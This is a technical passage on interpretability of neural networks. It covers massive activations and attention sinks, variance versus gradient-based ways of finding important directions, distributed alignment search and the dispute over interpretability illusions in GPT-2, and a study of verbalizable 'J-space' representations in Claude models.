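In transformers, a few coordinates often have by far the largest variances. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that one to three coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between activation vectors in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. These were often not the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour. But Olga Kovaleva and colleagues reported in *BERT Busters* (2021) that disabling a tiny number of unusually large normalization weights made BERT perform much worse.

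*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, suggests how both results could be true. In models such as Llama 2, a few activations, mostly at the first token of a text, were up to 100,000 times larger than the others, and their values hardly depended on the text. Setting them to zero ruined the model's performance, but setting them to their average values barely changed it. The model depends on these activations but gets almost no information about the text from how they vary.

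A few such values can dominate the covariance matrix. Suppose 4,096 coordinates each have variance 1, and one of them is then changed to equal 2,000 on one token in every 1,000. Its variance rises to about 4,000, or 49% of the total. The participation ratio falls from 4,096 to about 4, although the other 4,095 coordinates vary as before. The effective rank computed from the singular values falls only to about 3,900. Such large values are probably how two dimensions can hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream. A simple remedy is to leave out the first token of each text.

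Later work explains what the massive values do. Before each block, a transformer rescales the token's vector to a standard length. In the example, this divides every coordinate of the affected vector by about 31. The ordinary coordinates become close to zero, so the block receives nearly the same input for that token regardless of the text. Such a token can serve as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no other token is relevant, the head can put most of its weight on the sink, which contributes very little.

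Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that attention sinks stop information from mixing too much across tokens. That year, Enrique Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced both attention sinks and a drop in the entropy of middle-layer activations to massive activations at the first token. They proved that activations this large must lower the entropy. A single token can therefore make a model's middle layers look low-dimensional.

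### Image classifiers

In image classifiers, variance seems to be a better guide to which directions the network uses. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. Relatively few components explained much of the variance. At most layers, removing the highest-variance components one after another reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. People in a user study also found the components easier to interpret.

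"Relatively few" components can still be a large number. *NISP* (2017) reports that it takes 2,234 of the 4,096 components to hold 95% of the variance in AlexNet's last layer before classification. The comparison with neurons also doesn't show that low-variance components are unimportant. Removing a high-variance direction changes the activation vector more, so it would do more damage even if later layers weighted every direction equally.

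*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) projected activations from ResNet-18, an image classifier, onto their top principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the result. At intermediate layers, the two that classify an image by its distance from other images or from class averages were most accurate with about 100 components. Low-variance components improved the accuracy of the third, a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes. Distances depend mainly on directions of large variance, but a learned boundary can give extra weight to small differences, as a network's next layer can. These results show that the low-variance components contain useful information, but not that ResNet-18 uses it.

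### Ranking directions by their effect

A more direct approach is to rank directions by how much they affect the output. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation vector lists how much the output changes per unit step along each coordinate. Active subspaces, a method that Paul Constantine and colleagues developed for engineering simulations, uses gradients as follows:

1. Choose an output, and compute its gradient g at the activation vectors of many inputs.
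2. Average the matrices ggᵀ to get a d × d matrix G.
3. Keep the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the average squared change in the output per unit step, as long as the steps are small.

In the two-dimensional example, the gradient of y is (0.1, 5) on every input, so the method finds a single active direction, about one degree from the z axis.

But a direction can have a large gradient even if the activations never vary along it. Gradient-weighted PCA accounts for both variance and gradient by multiplying each centred activation vector by the square root of G before running PCA. The resulting variances are the eigenvalues of ΣG, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 26, the variance of y. Shrinking z and enlarging its weight to match changes Σ and G but not this eigenvalue, so the result no longer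 depends on the scale at which the network stores a feature.

Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues tested a related method, the local interaction basis, in 2024. It found directions more relevant to the computation than PCA did in small networks that performed modular addition or classified images, but it brought no substantial improvement on language models.

Gradients also describe only small steps. If a ReLU outputs zero, the gradient through it is zero, even though a larger step might switch it on. Interventions avoid this problem because they make the whole change and measure the result.

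### Learning a subspace by swapping

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses interventions to find a subspace. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as which of two people in a sentence comes first. For a single direction v of length 1, the search works like this:

1. Run the network on two inputs, A and B, and record their activation vectors a and b at a chosen place.
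2. Replace b with b + (v·a − v·b)v. This moves b to the same position along v as a and changes nothing perpendicular to v.
3. Run the rest of the network on B with the altered vector. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts for B if the variable had its value from A.
4. Adjust v by gradient descent until the two outputs match on as many pairs as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

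For a k-dimensional subspace, the search learns k perpendicular directions and swaps all k positions at once. Researchers then measure, preferably on new inputs, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the swap gives the predicted output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this measure assumes different variables occupy separate activations, which may not hold in real networks. If two variables overlap, swapping one also disturbs the other.

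### How a swap can use a dormant direction

A successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that copies a number. The network turns the input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ doesn't affect the output. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it were not. Only h₃ carries the number from input to output.

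The inputs 1 and 5 give the hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ from the second vector into the first gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Swapping along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that doesn't include h₃, also makes the output 5. The positions of the two vectors along v are 0.71 and 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0), to the first vector. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in position along v comes entirely from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, but the swap also changes h₂, which does affect the output and never varies in normal use.

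It helps to distinguish how a network encodes a variable from how later layers read it out. The encoding direction e is the change in the activation vector when the variable increases by one, here (1, 0, 1). The readout direction r contains the weights that the output gives to each coordinate, here (0, 2, 1). The two directions are 72 degrees apart. In a linear network such as this one, swapping the whole vector changes the output by e·r for each unit of difference between the inputs. Swapping along v changes it by

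(v·e)(v·r).

So a swap along v has an effect only if v overlaps with both e and r, and these overlaps can involve different coordinates. The product of the overlaps is 1 × 1 for h₃ and 0.71 × 1.41 for the misleading direction, so both swaps have an effect of 1.

The product is largest when v lies midway between the directions of e and r, where it equals (‖e‖‖r‖ + e·r)/2. Here that is 2.08, so the strongest swap changes the output twice as much as a real change of input does. If e and r are perpendicular, swapping the whole vector doesn't change the output, but swapping along the midway direction still changes it by ‖e‖‖r‖/2. A search for the most effective swap can therefore find a direction in a part of the network that normally contributes nothing.

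Variance is evidence only about what the activations encode. PCA is likely to find a direction along which activations vary strongly, even if no later layer reads it. Gradients instead estimate the direction that later layers read, regardless of how much the activations vary along it.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

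Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in that block's 3,072 hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong one, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

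The block's output matrix turns 3,072 values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on anything later. The "connected part" of the MLP direction is what remains after removing its component in those dimensions. The connected part of the residual-stream direction is the part that three of the name-copying heads can read.

| Swap | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
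|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 47% | 4% |
| Connected part of that direction | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 141% | 75% |
| Connected part of that direction | 128% | 63% |

The MLP results resemble the case in which e and r are nearly perpendicular, since swapping everything had almost no effect while swapping one direction had a large one. The researchers found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned. They expect to find such directions in most MLP blocks between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

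In the residual stream, the trained direction passed the same test. Its cosine similarity with the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention scores was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction. This is good evidence that DAS found a direction that later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS on the residual stream, which carries everything earlier blocks have written about a token, and checking the result by other means.

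Several of the researchers behind DAS disputed the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if a swap changes 4% of answers, the search has failed to find anything. In one of their own studies, swaps changed around 85%. They also criticized the use of the lead as a measure, because it can halve without the answer changing. With two possible answers, for example, this happens when a swap lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

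Wu and colleagues also applied the connected-part test to h₃, the direction in the tiny network that Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful. The connected part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 1 to 5 along that part gives an output of only 1.8, so h₃ keeps a fifth of its effect and fails the test. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps two fifths.

These figures depend on leaving the connected parts at their reduced lengths. If we rescale them to length 1, both become the same direction, (0, 0.89, 0.45), and swapping along it gives the full 5. Rescaling therefore removes the failure here, whereas Wu and colleagues claim that it makes the failure worse. The tiny network has only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish anything in it. The test is more meaningful in GPT-2's MLP block, which has up to 768 connected dimensions.

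The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment, swapping in the residual stream changed 70% of answers, and swapping in the MLP block changed 4%. The groups disagree about whether a direction like the one in the MLP block is an illusion. Wu and colleagues see it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the tiny network's hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. The MLP block could also contain two subspaces that really carry the position but cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the effect appears even with random weights.

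In the tiny network, we can tell the two directions apart by holding h₂ at zero, its usual value, during the swap. The swap along v then has no effect, while the swap of h₃ still works. But we need a reason to treat h₂ as a separate part of the network, and the activations alone don't provide one.

### Representations defined by their effect on words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. They define a set of directions entirely by readout:

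1. At a given layer, compute how a small change in a token's residual stream would change the final layer's residual stream, at that token and at every later one.
2. Average these derivatives over tokens and 1,000 prompts to get one d × d matrix, J.
3. Multiply the model's output matrix by J. The result contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, pointing in the direction that most increases that token's score on average.

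The active subspace method averages squared effects, so an effect that is positive in one context and negative in another still counts. In J, such effects cancel, leaving only the influence a direction has across many contexts.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and in the middle layers these vectors span most of the space, so they don't define a low-dimensional subspace. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of a few of these vectors, typically at most 25, with no negative weights. This is a version of the sparse-sum claim for one part of the activation vector. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. The true share could be larger, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

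To test what this small share does, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's average activation vector for each concept into a J-space part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped one concept for another along each part separately. Swapping along the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. But they rescaled both changes to the same size, which enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder, so the experiment compares effects per unit of length rather than at their natural size.

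A test with unspoken steps is more informative, since directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to affect what the model says. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model must first identify the animal. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also estimated directions for these intermediate concepts without using J, and found that 10% to 15% of the variance in these directions lay in the J-space. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to come from later layers writing the concept into the J-space.

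In the middle layers, the next MLP block also amplified the J-space vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A component with small variance can therefore have a large effect, as z does in the two-dimensional example.

The network also uses the rest of the variance, however. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or extract an answer from a passage about as well as before. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of a question about a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
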